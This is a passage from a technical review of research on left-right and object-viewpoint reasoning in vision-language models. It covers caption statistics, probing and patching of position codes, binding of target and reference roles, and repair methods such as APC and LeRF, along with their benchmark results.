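By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. Kamath and colleagues argue that people leave out spatial relations because they try not to say more than they need to. "A cat and a dog" is usually enough, while "a cat left of a dog" adds detail and leaves it unclear whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's.

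Rarity is only part of the explanation, since 0.1% of LAION-2B is still about two million captions. CLIP-style training also does little to make a model use the spatial words in those captions, because the task is to match each picture in a batch with its caption. *What's left can't be right* points out that a model can match "a tiger on the left side" by recognising the tiger if no other picture in the batch contains one.

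None of these counts separates the viewer's left from an object's own left. *What's left can't be right* notes that this would require people to check each caption's viewpoint by hand. Few of the labelled statements about the VSR photographs used the object's frame. This is only a rough guide to ordinary captions, where the proportion could be quite different, because VSR is a dataset of statements about spatial relations.

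### Learning left and right from scratch

Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, studied what a model needs to see to learn left and right. Each of their images is a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects, and each object is a single pixel with a number for its type. The captions take the form "3 is on the left of 7". They trained small CLIP-style models on these image-caption pairs and tested them on objects that had never appeared together in training.

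The models learned the relation and applied it to the new combinations. Training on more types of object improved accuracy greatly, while showing each pair in more positions made little difference. The model that Yamamoto and colleagues examined most closely was trained on pairs drawn from 15 types of object, with ten pictures for each ordered pair, or 2,100 two-object pictures.

Yamamoto and colleagues also found how the model tells left from right. In a transformer, attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the result. One part of the vision encoder gave more attention to whichever object was farther right, whatever its type. This came from an interaction between the position codes and the rest of the input. When they removed that interaction, the model's ability to tell left from right fell to about chance.

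A CLIP-style model can therefore learn left and right from clear captions. The toy data make this easier than ordinary captions, because every pair of objects appears in both orders, so recognising the objects isn't enough to choose the caption. But the objects are single pixels, which have no front, so the experiment covers only camera-view relations. It doesn't show how much data a model would need to learn an object's own left.

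### Does changing the training data help?

The corpus counts show only a correlation. Spatial language is rare in training text, and models trained on that text are poor at spatial relations, but other features of those models could cause the problem. Experiments that change the training data provide better evidence of the cause.

Kamath and colleagues report that increasing model and dataset size doesn't produce spatial skills by default, but that training on captions written with instructions to include the missing information helps. Their spatial test uses only "on", "under", "left of" and "right of" for pairs of household objects, so it provides little evidence about how models handle an object's point of view.

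Other experiments added orientation labels to the training data. *Is 'Right' Right?* (2024), which introduces the benchmark EgoOrientBench, argues that existing training data label orientation inconsistently. Training VLMs on labels that always use the viewer's perspective improved their scores on the benchmark. Tasnim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 27,000 DORI examples and then tested it on other benchmarks. Its accuracy on whether two objects point in parallel directions rose from 11.4% to 38.1%, but its accuracy on which side of one object faces another rose only from 11.4% to 14.0%, and on relative depth from 64.1% to 65.3%.

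Liang and colleagues' orientation training also raised a VLM's score on three kinds of orientation question in *3DSRBench* from 30.0% to 40.0%, without using any examples from that benchmark. This gain is harder to interpret because, if they used the benchmark's strict marking, a model could score higher just by guessing more consistently.

These results suggest that a shortage of clear orientation labels is part of the problem. None of the experiments varied only how often the training text used each frame of reference, so they don't show that caption writers' viewpoint causes models to default to the camera's view.

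A direct test would train two models on the same pictures, with the same number of statements about left and right, each naming its frame of reference. One model would see only camera-view statements, while half of the other's statements would describe the object's own left and right. The caption explanation would be much less plausible if the second model still answered from the camera's view when a question specified the object's, or if the first model answered object-view questions just as well as the second.

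## What can be read and changed inside the models

In training experiments, researchers alter a whole model and then examine its answers. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine and change its activations while it processes a question. Most activation studies cover camera-view relations, but they show where models store information that an object-view question would also need.

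### Reading, removing and swapping

Probing, the method behind the earlier results on depth order and rotated pictures, tests whether information is present in a model. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the information may not affect later layers.

Ablation means removing something inside a model and checking whether its answers get worse. If they do, the model needed what was removed, unless the removal also damaged something else.

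Counterfactual patching uses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a picture and its mirror image. The experimenter runs the model on both and copies some activations from the first run into the second. If the model then gives the answer that belongs to the first input, the copied activations are enough to change the answer. Most studies use only questions that the model answers correctly for both inputs, so they explain its successes better than its mistakes.

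### Mirroring the position code

Suppose a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate. Flipping it horizontally changes the content of the patches (the cup's handle now points the other way), the position codes paired with that content in the vision encoder, and the order and position numbers of the visual tokens in the language model. In November 2026, Cui, Yang and colleagues changed these separately. For a picture W patches wide, with columns numbered from 0, they gave each patch in column w the position code of column W − 1 − w without moving any pixels.

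They then compared the model's answers with its answers when the picture was actually flipped. The table shows the results for 383 left-right questions from CV-Bench. "Stable" answers are those to questions the model got right for both the original and flipped pictures.

| Model | Matches the flipped-picture answer, before the change | Matches it after mirroring the encoder's code | Stable answers changed by mirroring the encoder's code | Stable answers changed by mirroring the language model's position numbers |
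|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% | 93.9% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% | 88.5% | 2.5% |

Mirroring the language model's position numbers changed at most 2.8% of the stable answers in any test, regardless of the model, the order of the options or how the picture was divided.

The large effect of the encoder's position code follows partly from the encoder's design. Apart from this code, a vision encoder treats a patch nearly the same wherever it lies, so swapping the codes is almost the same as moving the patches. The small effect of the language model's position numbers is more informative, though the test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL, where these numbers barely affect the computation. They affect it much more in InternVL3-2B. Reversing the order of the visual tokens entering the language model also changed few answers,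 at most about 3% in any model.

The questions had only two possible answers, so any disturbance that changed an answer would produce the one expected for the flipped picture. Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore tried rearranging the code in other ways. Shifting it sideways by half the picture's width changed 78% to 84% of the stable answers, nearly as many as mirroring did. Randomly shuffling the columns changed more answers when it reversed the order of the two objects than when it kept the order, by 19 to 31 percentage points. But shuffles that kept the order still changed 17% to 44% of answers, so some of the effect comes from disruption rather than the reversed order.

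The order of the objects alone doesn't easily explain the effect of the half-width shift. The shift reverses the order of two objects on opposite sides of the picture but keeps the order of two objects on the same side. In InternVL3-2B, it changed 97% of the answers when the order stayed the same and 83% when the order was reversed. The shift always moves the target to the other half of the picture, so a model that judges "left" partly by where the target lies in the picture, without comparing it with the reference object, would behave like this. Cui, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two possibilities.

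Questions with four options give clearer evidence of direction. On What'sUp, a set of photographs of household objects, the options were "left", "right", "on" and "under". Mirroring the code switched 72% to 95% of the stable left-right answers to the opposite side. Random shuffles also changed many answers, but in the Qwen models usually less than a third of those changes were to the opposite side, about what a random choice among the other three options would give.

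The models also need the code. Ablating its horizontal part lowered accuracy on left and right to between 48% and 50% in the three models tested, while accuracy on up and down changed by at most 5.6 points.

The effect depends on a few layers of the encoder. Of the 32 layers in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, 28 mostly compare patches within small windows, and the other four compare patches across the whole picture. In the 7B model, mirroring the code in those four layers alone changed as many stable answers as mirroring it in all 32. Mirroring it in the other 28 changed only 6.7% of them. The last layer accounted for most of the effect.

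Mirroring the code also damaged other abilities, so it is a much cruder intervention than changing one spatial relation. The models could no longer read single printed words, although about a third of their attempts began with the word's last letters in reverse order. Accuracy on counting questions fell by 16 to 18 points in the two Qwen2.5-VL models.

### From the picture to the words for the objects

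The position code puts the layout into the visual tokens, and the language model then has to use it. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied this step in five small VLMs. Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model has to name the colour of the square on a given side of another.

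Probes trained to classify squares as first, second or third from the visual tokens covering them also produced consistent predictions for the empty background. These predictions formed strips lined up with the squares, so the background tokens also contain information about the layout.

Patching showed that position information in the tokens around an object can affect the model's answer. Cui, Prakash and colleagues replaced the tokens for the left and right squares with tokens from another picture, chosen so that the colours stayed the same and only the position information changed. Replacing the squares' tokens alone had no reliable effect on Qwen2-VL-7B's answer. When they also replaced the tokens for the surrounding strips, the model switched to the square on the opposite side.

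They also removed the order from the visual tokens by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of a picture, and taking the background from an empty picture. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. Patching the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 of the language model now changed the answer, so the language model had computed its own order as a backup. The position-code study found something similar in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B. Each had fewer than 50 stable answers once the encoder's horizontal code was gone, but reversing the order and position numbers in the language model changed about 30% of them.

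Strengthening the encoder's signal can correct mistakes on ordinary photographs. Cui, Prakash and colleagues added the directions found by their probes to every visual token, without telling the model where the objects were. This corrected 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40% of Gemma-3-4B's on questions about left, right, above and below. Adding random directions corrected 13% and 10%, respectively. They set the strength of the change separately for each question, which favours the method, but report that the gains persist when they choose it using other pictures.

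Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked at the words in the question. They placed computer-drawn objects at each position in a 4-by-4 grid and asked questions such as "Is there a dog?" For each position, they took the activation at the word for the object and subtracted that word's average over all 16 positions:

ID(i, j) = average over objects of [activation at position (i, j) − average activation over all positions]

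Subtracting the average removes most of what is specific to a dog, and averaging over many objects leaves a vector for the position. Kang and colleagues call these vectors spatial IDs. In the middle layers, they form an approximate grid like the one in the pictures. A linear function of the position codes accounts for roughly 85% or more of the variation in the spatial IDs, which suggests that they derive from those codes.

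Swapping activations between a photograph and its mirror image shows where in the model spatial information moves from the visual tokens to the text tokens. Swapping the visual tokens' activations had a strong effect in the early layers and little in the later ones. Swapping only the activations for the object words had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. By the later layers, the answer depended on the text tokens.

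The IDs can also change a model's answers. In 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, Kang and colleagues added IDs for the opposite side to the words for objects in photographs. In the median model, just under 65% of the answers reversed. Random vectors of the same size reversed 29.5%, so a large part of the effect, but not all of it, is specific to the IDs.

Kang and colleagues checked whether the IDs were already wrong when two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, gave wrong answers. They often were, so errors on these camera-view questions tended to start before the language model compared the positions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing an object's height in the grid also changed the answers about "in front of" and "behind". This fits the use of height as a depth cue and suggests that a flat grid has to represent both height and depth.

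### Which object is the target?

To answer a question about how two objects are positioned relative to each other, a model has to know where they are and attach each position to the correct role, which researchers call binding. For example, if a cup is to the left of a plate, the answer is "left" when the cup is the target and "right" when the plate is.

A model may link a pair of objects with "left" without registering which object the question is about. It would then answer "left" even after "cup" and "plate" are swapped in the question, and only one of the two answers would be right. Cui, Yang and colleagues found this pattern in 64% to 93% of the left-right and up-down errors that three models made on CV-Bench, and suggest that this kind of binding failure may be the cause.

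The pattern is weaker evidence of a binding problem than it seems. Because the two possible answers are opposites, a model that repeats its wrong answer after the exchange gets the second question right. A model that is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors would therefore show the pattern in 90% of its errors, without any special difficulty with binding. The three models' accuracies ranged from 72% to 90%, so ordinary errors could produce much of the result. A fixed preference for one word could also contribute. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71% of the left-right questions, although "left" was correct for 48%. A model could also show the pattern if it judged the target's position in the picture and ignored the reference object, since it would answer "left" for both of two objects in the left half.

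In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt looked inside the models for the roles objects play in a spatial relation. In September 2026, they tested LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B with pairs of inputs in which the objects swap either places in the picture or roles in the question. Either swap reverses the correct answer.

When the objects swapped places, patching the visual tokens restored the original answer in the early and middle layers. Patching the words for the two objects restored it in the middle layers, and patching the last token before the answer restored it in the late layers. When only the roles changed, patching the words for the objects and the last token had the main effect. Patching the visual tokens could have no effect in this case, because they come before the question and are identical in both runs. Changing the position information at the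 words for the objects, as Kang and colleagues did, reversed up to 75%, 94% and 88% of the three models' answers.

Song and colleagues then calculated a role direction. For each object, they took the activation at its word when it was the target and subtracted the activation at its word when it was the reference object. They averaged the differences over many objects and over wordings that mention the target first or the reference object first, so that word order couldn't explain the result. Pushing the activations against this direction reduced the models' preference for the correct answer more than pushing them in random directions.

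Pushing the models' internal representations in the correct direction, which Song and colleagues had calculated from drawings of simple shapes, helped a little. The table shows how often the models correctly answered both a question about a What'sUp photograph and its role-reversed version.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 70.6% | 73.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 96.1% | 96.6% |
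| Pixtral-12B | 69.1% | 72.3% |

The role information therefore affects the answers, but strengthening it in this way corrects only a small share of the mistakes. To answer an object-view question, a model must also take the axes from the reference object. The shapes in these drawings have no front, so the role direction can't show whether a model does this.

### Answers that ignore the picture, or go against it

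The results of a probe and an intervention can agree and still be misleading. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (June 2026) adds a simple control by replacing the picture with a plain grey one. If the accuracy stays the same, the model wasn't using the picture. The study applies this control to camera-view questions from ViewSpatial-Bench, reduced to two opposite answers so that guessing scores 50%. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

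| Relation | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy with the picture | Model's accuracy with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The model's answers about left and right depend on the picture, since accuracy falls to chance without it, but its answers about above and below don't seem to. It got about 99% of the "above" questions right but only 40% of the "below" ones, so it leaned heavily towards answering "above". Strengthening the vertical direction in its activations raised its accuracy from 59% to 79%, but the same change raised it by almost as much with a grey image, so the gain doesn't show that the model had unused knowledge of the picture.

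The study attributes the probe's 94.1% to the model's preference for "above". But a constant preference couldn't produce that score, because the probe has to separate the "above" questions from the "below" ones. The activations must also contain information about each question, which could come from the picture or from the names of the objects, since lamps are usually above tables. The grey-image control shows that the model's answers don't depend on the picture, but it doesn't show where the probe's information comes from.

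On the 153 questions about depth, the model scored 31.4% with the picture, which is too far below 50% to be due to chance even with so few questions. Without the picture, its score was closer to 50%. In seven of eight models, strengthening the direction that probes associate with the correct depth made the answers worse. The study concludes that the models represent depth but use it with the wrong sign. In Qwen3-VL-8B, rotating the activations by about 180 degrees raised accuracy from 21% to 77%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed a small amount of training to correct its answers, and none of the nine methods worked for Pixtral-12B.

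Fourteen models from six families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, showed a broadly similar pattern. All but the weakest used the picture for left and right, relied mostly on a prior for above and below, and scored at or below chance on depth. The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the picture correctly to judge which of two things was closer to the camera in 3DSRBench, and to judge front and behind in What'sUp's tabletop scenes. It also used the picture for "on" and "under".

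The models may therefore have learned a different convention for "in front of" from the one in the benchmark, which is the study's preferred explanation. Under translation, the convention common in Hausa, the farther object is in front. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B which object was "closer" or "farther" raised its score only to 32.7%. This seems to rule out a problem with the words, but only if "front" in the benchmark means nearer. If the labels follow translation and "front" was converted into "closer", correct answers would be marked wrong in both versions. Checking a sample of the photographs by hand would settle this.

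### A layout in three dimensions

Answering a question from an object's point of view requires knowing where things are in the scene, not just in the picture. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (May 2026), Wang and Gao looked for a representation of these scene positions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They showed the models short videos in which a virtual camera moves around coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders.

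In one layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, position accounted for only 0.085% of the activations' total strength, compared with 11.9% for colour. To bring out the position information, Wang and Gao averaged the activations for each kind of object, such as a red cube, over many random scenes. The average keeps what is specific to red cubes and loses where they were. Wang and Gao then removed the directions that describe these averages from the activations and examined what was left.

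They measured how well the remainder matched the scene with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is what remains of the activation for object i, and wᵢⱼ is close to 1 when objects i and j are near each other and close to 0 when they are far apart. The energy is low when nearby objects have similar activations. Compared with random rearrangements of the same activations, the energy was lowest in the middle layers, around layer 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layer 18 of InternVL3-8B.

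Wang and Gao call this layout allocentric, meaning that it doesn't depend on the observer. The energy can't establish that because it depends on the distances between objects, which are the same whether the axes belong to the room or to the camera. A map drawn from the camera's position would score just as well. To show that the layout is independent of the camera, an experimenter would have to find it using one camera path and check that it gives the same coordinates for the same scene with another.

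The evidence that the models use the layout is also incomplete. Wang and Gao pushed an object's activation along one axis of the layout, and a probe's estimate of the object's position moved in the expected direction in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 for a control direction. But they had derived the axis from the probe itself and measured the probe's estimate instead of the model's answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the layout controls the answer.

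In another test, Wang and Gao swapped the objects' colours without moving anything. This changed 41% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about which of two objects was closer to a third, compared with 49% when the objects swapped positions. They take this as a sign that colour interferes with spatial judgment, but the questions identify objects by colour and shape. After the colour swap, "the magenta cube" may be a different cube or may not exist, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

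Training provides better evidence that the layout matters. Wang and Gao trained both models on 500 batches of their simple scenes, with and without a penalty for high energy. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of real rooms, the penalty raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score from 29.3% to 35.6% and InternVL3-8B's from 36.7% to 42.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the easiest relative-direction questions rose from 47.9% to 60.0%. These questions involve an imagined viewpoint because they describe someone standing at one object and facing another. The gain suggests that a better layout helps with such questions, but it doesn't show how the model uses the layout to determine what is on the observer's left.

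### The steps that an object's own left would add

Together, these studies suggest how models answer camera-view questions. The position code would put the layout into the visual tokens, the words for the objects would receive the objects' positions, and the roles would determine the answer. Interventions support each step, but in different models and with different pictures. Cui, Yang and colleagues describe part of this process as a possibility and say they haven't tested it as a whole.

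For an object-view question, some steps have much less support. The table covers the studies in this section and the probing studies described earlier.

| Information | Can a probe read it? | Does changing it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right position in the picture | Yes | Yes |
| Which object is the target | Yes | Yes |
| Which object is nearer to the camera | Yes | In some models |
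| Which way an object faces | Partly, mostly at close range | Not tested |
| Position along the object's own axes | Not tested | Not tested |

Cui, Yang and colleagues state that they didn't test questions in other reference frames. Song and colleagues studied only left, right, above and below in the picture, and Wang and Gao's relative-position questions use the camera's axes in the first frame. The models in these studies are also small compared with the leading commercial ones, whose weights outside researchers can't inspect. Larger models might handle these steps differently.

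Patching, which swaps activations between two inputs, could test whether a model uses an object's direction to answer questions from that object's point of view. The two pictures would differ only in whether a car faces the camera or directly away. A ball stays in the same place, so its position relative to the car reverses from the car's point of view but not from the camera's. If a probe can read the car's direction but swapping the car's activations never changes the answer from the car's point of view, the model isn't using the direction it represents. If the swap does change that answer, later layers must be combining the car's direction with the ball's position, at least in those pictures.

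Researchers usually patch only the pairs that a model answers correctly, which would cause problems here. A model that always answers from the camera's view gets only one of the two pictures right, so it would leave no pairs to patch. A model that guesses between two answers gets both right a quarter of the time by luck. Researchers would therefore need a model that answers object-view questions reliably, or they would have to patch the failures too.

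## Repairs as experiments: what helps when a missing step is supplied

Few models answer object-view questions reliably enough for a patching experiment. Other researchers have tried to repair the failures by supplying steps that the models seem to lack. Each repair also tests whether the missing step contributed to the failure. For example, if a model succeeds once it is given an object's facing direction, then working out that direction was a bottleneck. Depth write-back tested a single camera-view step in this way.

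A failed repair is harder to interpret, because the supplied information may be wrong or the model may be unable to read it. Even a successful repair can be ambiguous if it supplies several steps at once or adds training on similar questions.

### Redrawing the scene from the object's position

Lee, Je and colleagues, in *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation*, built a system called Abstract Perspective Change (APC). It turns an object-view question into a camera-view question about a much simpler picture. Suppose the question is whether a dog is to the left or right of a chair from a woman's perspective. APC takes these steps:

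1. The VLM lists the objects that matter, here the woman, the dog and the chair.
2. A detection program finds each object, and a segmentation program traces its outline.
3. A depth program estimates the distance of every pixel. APC uses the median position of an object's pixels as its location.
4. Orient Anything, the predecessor of Orient Anything V2, estimates which way each object faces.
5. The VLM picks out the woman as the viewpoint, and APC converts all the positions to her axes.
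6. The VLM answers a version of the question that no longer mentions her perspective. It gets either a list of coordinates or a drawing of coloured cubes as they would look from her position.

In the drawing, the dog might become a blue cube and the chair a red one, so the VLM only has to identify which side of the red cube the blue one is on. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. As in COMFORT#, an object counts as visible if it is in front of the viewer.

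| Task | VLM alone | APC with coordinates | APC with a drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMFORT++, left or right | 43.3% | 88.7% | 89.7% |
| COMFORT++, visibility | 51.3% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| COMFORT++, which object it faces | 43.0% | 62.0% | 88.3% |
| 3DSRBench, left or right | 35.0% | 71.9% | 72.8% |
| 3DSRBench, visibility | 45.1% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| 3DSRBench, which object it faces | 53.5% | 61.0% | 66.5% |

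Lee and colleagues used 3DSRBench's strict marking for both benchmarks, so some of APC's gain may come from answering more consistently. But a model that guessed consistently would score only 50%, about 40 points below APC's score on left and right in COMFORT++.

A small VLM can therefore do the last step, comparing two positions, when it sees them from the right viewpoint. It must fail at at least one of the steps that APC took over, which include judging depth, reading the facing direction and changing the axes. Because APC supplies all of these together, the gain doesn't show which of them the model was missing.

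The two versions of APC give the VLM the same estimated positions, one as coordinates and the other as a drawing. The drawing version scored 19 points higher on visibility in COMFORT++ and 26 points higher on facing. The coordinates were already in the viewer's axes, so the VLM could have judged visibility by checking whether one number was positive. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to simple logical errors. A small VLM can therefore have adequate information in the right frame and still fail to use it.

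More realistic pictures helped less. Lee and colleagues also tried giving the VLM images from ViewCrafter, which generates a full image of the scene from the new viewpoint. The VLM then scored 32.3% on left and right in COMFORT++ and 28.4% in 3DSRBench. The generated scenes were often distorted, and each question took about 260 seconds, compared with 17 for APC.

*MindJourney* (2025) also supplies imagined views, using a video model that simulates camera movements. *Probing the effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-time Scaling* (Jha, 2025) compared ways of choosing the most helpful views. A better method improved results on one benchmark, SAT-Real, but no method brought consistent gains on the harder MMSI-Bench. Jha suggests that the imagined views lack enough fine detail.

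### Replacing the picture with coordinates

Wang and colleagues introduced the Allocentric Perceiver in February 2026. Unlike APC, it first sorts the questions. Its router, a prompt with worked examples, divides them into three groups: positions from the camera's viewpoint, positions from an object's viewpoint, and properties such as colour. For camera-view questions, it keeps the camera's axes.

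The system then uses a detection program to locate the objects. If the program has trouble finding a "light-colored wooden picnic table", the VLM shortens the description to "wooden picnic table" and then "picnic table". Another program picks the candidate that best matches the original wording. A depth program estimates where the objects are in space, combining evidence from all the pictures if there are several.

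The system uses a head-pose program to find which way a person is facing. For other objects, it asks the VLM for the facing direction in several differently worded prompts and takes the most common answer. After changing the axes, the system gives the VLM each object's coordinates, distance and size as text, and the VLM answers without seeing the picture.

Wang and colleagues tested this on selected tasks from ViewSpatial-Bench and 3DSRBench. Guessing would score about 34% on the object-view tasks and 35% on the camera-view ones.

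| Model | Object view, alone | Object view, with the system | Camera view, alone | Camera view, with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.9% | 41.3% | 52.3% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 35.9% | 46.7% | 54.6% | 61.7% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 39.6% | 50.3% | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 50.8% | 52.3% | 60.6% |

Accuracy improved most on the 3DSRBench task about an object's own left and right, where GPT-4o rose from 44.7% to 66.3% and InternVL2.5-38B from 36.7% to 66.8%. Four quite different models improved, which suggests that explicit geometry helps generally, but some scores are near 50%, so the system still gets many questions wrong.

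Wang and colleagues left the picture out of the last step because they suspected it pulls models toward the camera's view. Putting it back changed the overall scores by only about 1.5 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on left and right fell from 52.6% to 45.7%, which fits their suspicion, but the 32B version's fell only from 61.6% to 61.0%. The larger model could apparently follow the coordinates even when it was also given the picture.

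The suspicion that the pictures interfere came from an earlier test on ViewSpatial-Bench without the added geometry. Removing the pictures lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's camera-view accuracy by 14.8 points but raised its object-view accuracy by 1.1 points. This is weak evidence, since a model that was guessing on the object-view questions would also lose no accuracy without the pictures.

### Why APC helped in one study and hurt in another

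In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues tested APC with a newer VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, to compare it with their own method, LeRF, which trains the same VLM to draw an object's axes. APC made the model worse on almost everything. The last column gives the results for LeRF.

| Task | Qwen3.5-9B | With APC | LeRF-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSpatial, camera view | 80.2% | 42.2% | 74.3% |
| OmniSpatial, object view | 47.1% | 27.7% | 54.0% |
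| OmniSpatial, imagined viewpoint | 44.6% | 30.1% | 55.7% |
| 3DSRBench, orientation | 48.2% | 45.0% | 53.8% |
| ViewSpatial-Bench, direction of object | 65.5% | 37.5% | 74.2% |
| ViewSpatial-Bench, way person faces | 56.2% | 59.3% | 61.9% |

Differences in question type probably explain much of the conflict. Lee and colleagues used two-choice questions that depended only on where things were and which way they faced. OmniSpatial's object-view questions also involve number, size and order, which a few coloured cubes or coordinates may not preserve. GPT-4-turbo scored 34.0% on these questions without any picture, and Qwen3.5-9B with APC scored lower, which suggests that the conversion removed information the model needed.

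The camera-view scores support this explanation. Those questions require no change of viewpoint, but APC rebuilds the scene anyway, and accuracy on them fell by almost half. The Allocentric Perceiver, which keeps the camera's axes for such questions, improved camera-view scores.

Lee and colleagues also adapted APC to their test. The drawing normally leaves out anything behind the viewer, which may include the object a question is about. For 3DSRBench's questions about left and right, they moved the virtual camera backwards so that every object would appear. They turned the benchmark's questions about front and behind into questions about visibility.

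The newer VLM also had more correct answers to lose. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.5% on ViewSpatial-Bench's questions about the direction of objects, compared with 35.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If a detection program picks the wrong person or a depth estimate is poor, the error does more harm to the stronger model, which is more likely to have answered correctly without it.

APC improved only one of these scores, the one for which way a person faces. The orientation program supplies that answer almost directly. The score rose by 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 10 points for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B (from 51.0% to 60.8%). Reading the facing direction therefore seems to be one of the weak steps, though not the only one.

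### Stating which way a person faces

Some repairs address only facing direction. Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, trained the 2023 model LLaVA-1.5-13B to state the direction before answering. In one version, the model first writes the positions of a person's shoulders and hips, then chooses one of eight directions. If the right shoulder appears to the right of the left one, the person is facing away from the camera.

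Another version gives each object a position and one of ten directions, so it also works for animals and chairs. In both versions, the model writes this information with special tokens added to its vocabulary. Leonard and Murray also trained controls that wrote the same information in ordinary words.

In the computer-drawn scenes, the untrained model was right every time when the person faced roughly the same way as the camera and wrong every time when the person faced roughly the opposite way. A model that always answered from the camera's view would get the same scores. After training with the shoulder and hip positions, the model scored at least 95% on both kinds of scene.

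The results on photographs were more mixed. Accuracy rose from 14% to between 84% and 91%, depending on the version, for people facing the camera, but fell from about 80% to between 58% and 75% for people facing away. The control versions did about as well as the special tokens, so the form of the information mattered little.

The test had only 45 photographs. Judging from the scores, the person faced the camera in about three-quarters of them, so a model that always swapped left and right would have scored about 75% overall. The trained versions scored 78% to 86%. They didn't swap every answer, since they still answered correctly for most of the people facing away. But the photographs are much weaker evidence that the model learned to read direction than the computer-drawn scenes are.

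Leonard and Murray also found units in the untrained model whose activity varied with the person's facing direction, and more of them after training. They conclude that the model had the relevant information but didn't organise it in a usable form. However, they counted any unit whose activity differed between conditions at the 5% significance level, and about one unit in twenty would pass that test by chance. They also didn't test whether changing those units affected the answers.

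### Drawing the object's axes on the picture

Xiao and colleagues first used Orient Anything V2 to estimate axes and drew them on pictures. A VLM then answered object-view questions much better. The VLM still had to judge depth and work out where the target lay relative to the axes, so this comes close to supplying the facing direction alone. They then developed LeRF to teach a VLM to produce the axes itself.

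LeRF answers in two stages. The model first decides whether the question needs another viewpoint. If so, it names the reference object and predicts four points in the picture: the object's centre and the ends of its front, left and up axes. For an imagined viewpoint, it places the axes where the observer would stand.

A simple program draws the axes as red, green and blue arrows. An arrow pointing almost straight toward or away from the camera would be too short to see, so the program replaces it with a circle containing a dot if the axis points toward the camera, or a cross if it points away. The model then answers from the marked picture without access to the numbers it predicted.

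In training, the model first learns to predict axes from collections of people and objects with known directions. About 20% of these examples require no axes. The model then practises on about 8,000 spatial questions through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct final answers.

LeRF made the model much better at drawing axes. The table shows how often all three arrows were within 30 degrees of the correct directions in the picture.

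| Model | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.9% | 5.7% |
| LeRF-4B | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| LeRF-9B | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| Orient Anything V2 | 44.8% | 83.2% |

The 9B model improved by more than 65 points here but by only 7 points on OmniSpatial's object-view questions. This is probably partly because the original model was better at recognizing directions than at drawing them. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B drew better axes than Qwen3.5-9B, although it scored lower on every benchmark in Xiao and colleagues' comparison. Qwen3.5-9B also correctly answered 65.5% of questions about where objects lay from a person's viewpoint, which would be surprising if it could recognize which way the person faced in only 4% of cases.

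Xiao and colleagues varied the training and the drawing separately. These are the 9B model's scores on OmniSpatial.

| Version | Camera view | Object view | Imagined viewpoint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.2% | 47.1% | 44.6% | 52.8% |
| Learns axes only | 69.8% | 34.5% | 34.2% | 40.9% |
| Practises questions only, no axes drawn | 80.3% | 49.4% | 45.2% | 54.3% |
| Learns axes, then practises, no axes drawn | 72.9% | 54.6% | 49.4% | 57.2% |
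| Learns axes, then practises with axes drawn | 74.3% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 58.0% |

Learning axes alone made the model worse, perhaps because the narrow training damaged its general reasoning. But learning axes before practising raised object-view accuracy by 7 points, compared with about 2 for practice alone.

Seeing the arrows made no difference to the object-view score, so the training must have changed how the model uses the original picture. The arrows did help with imagined viewpoints, perhaps because nothing else in the picture shows where the observer is or which way they face. The gain was only about five of the 83 questions.

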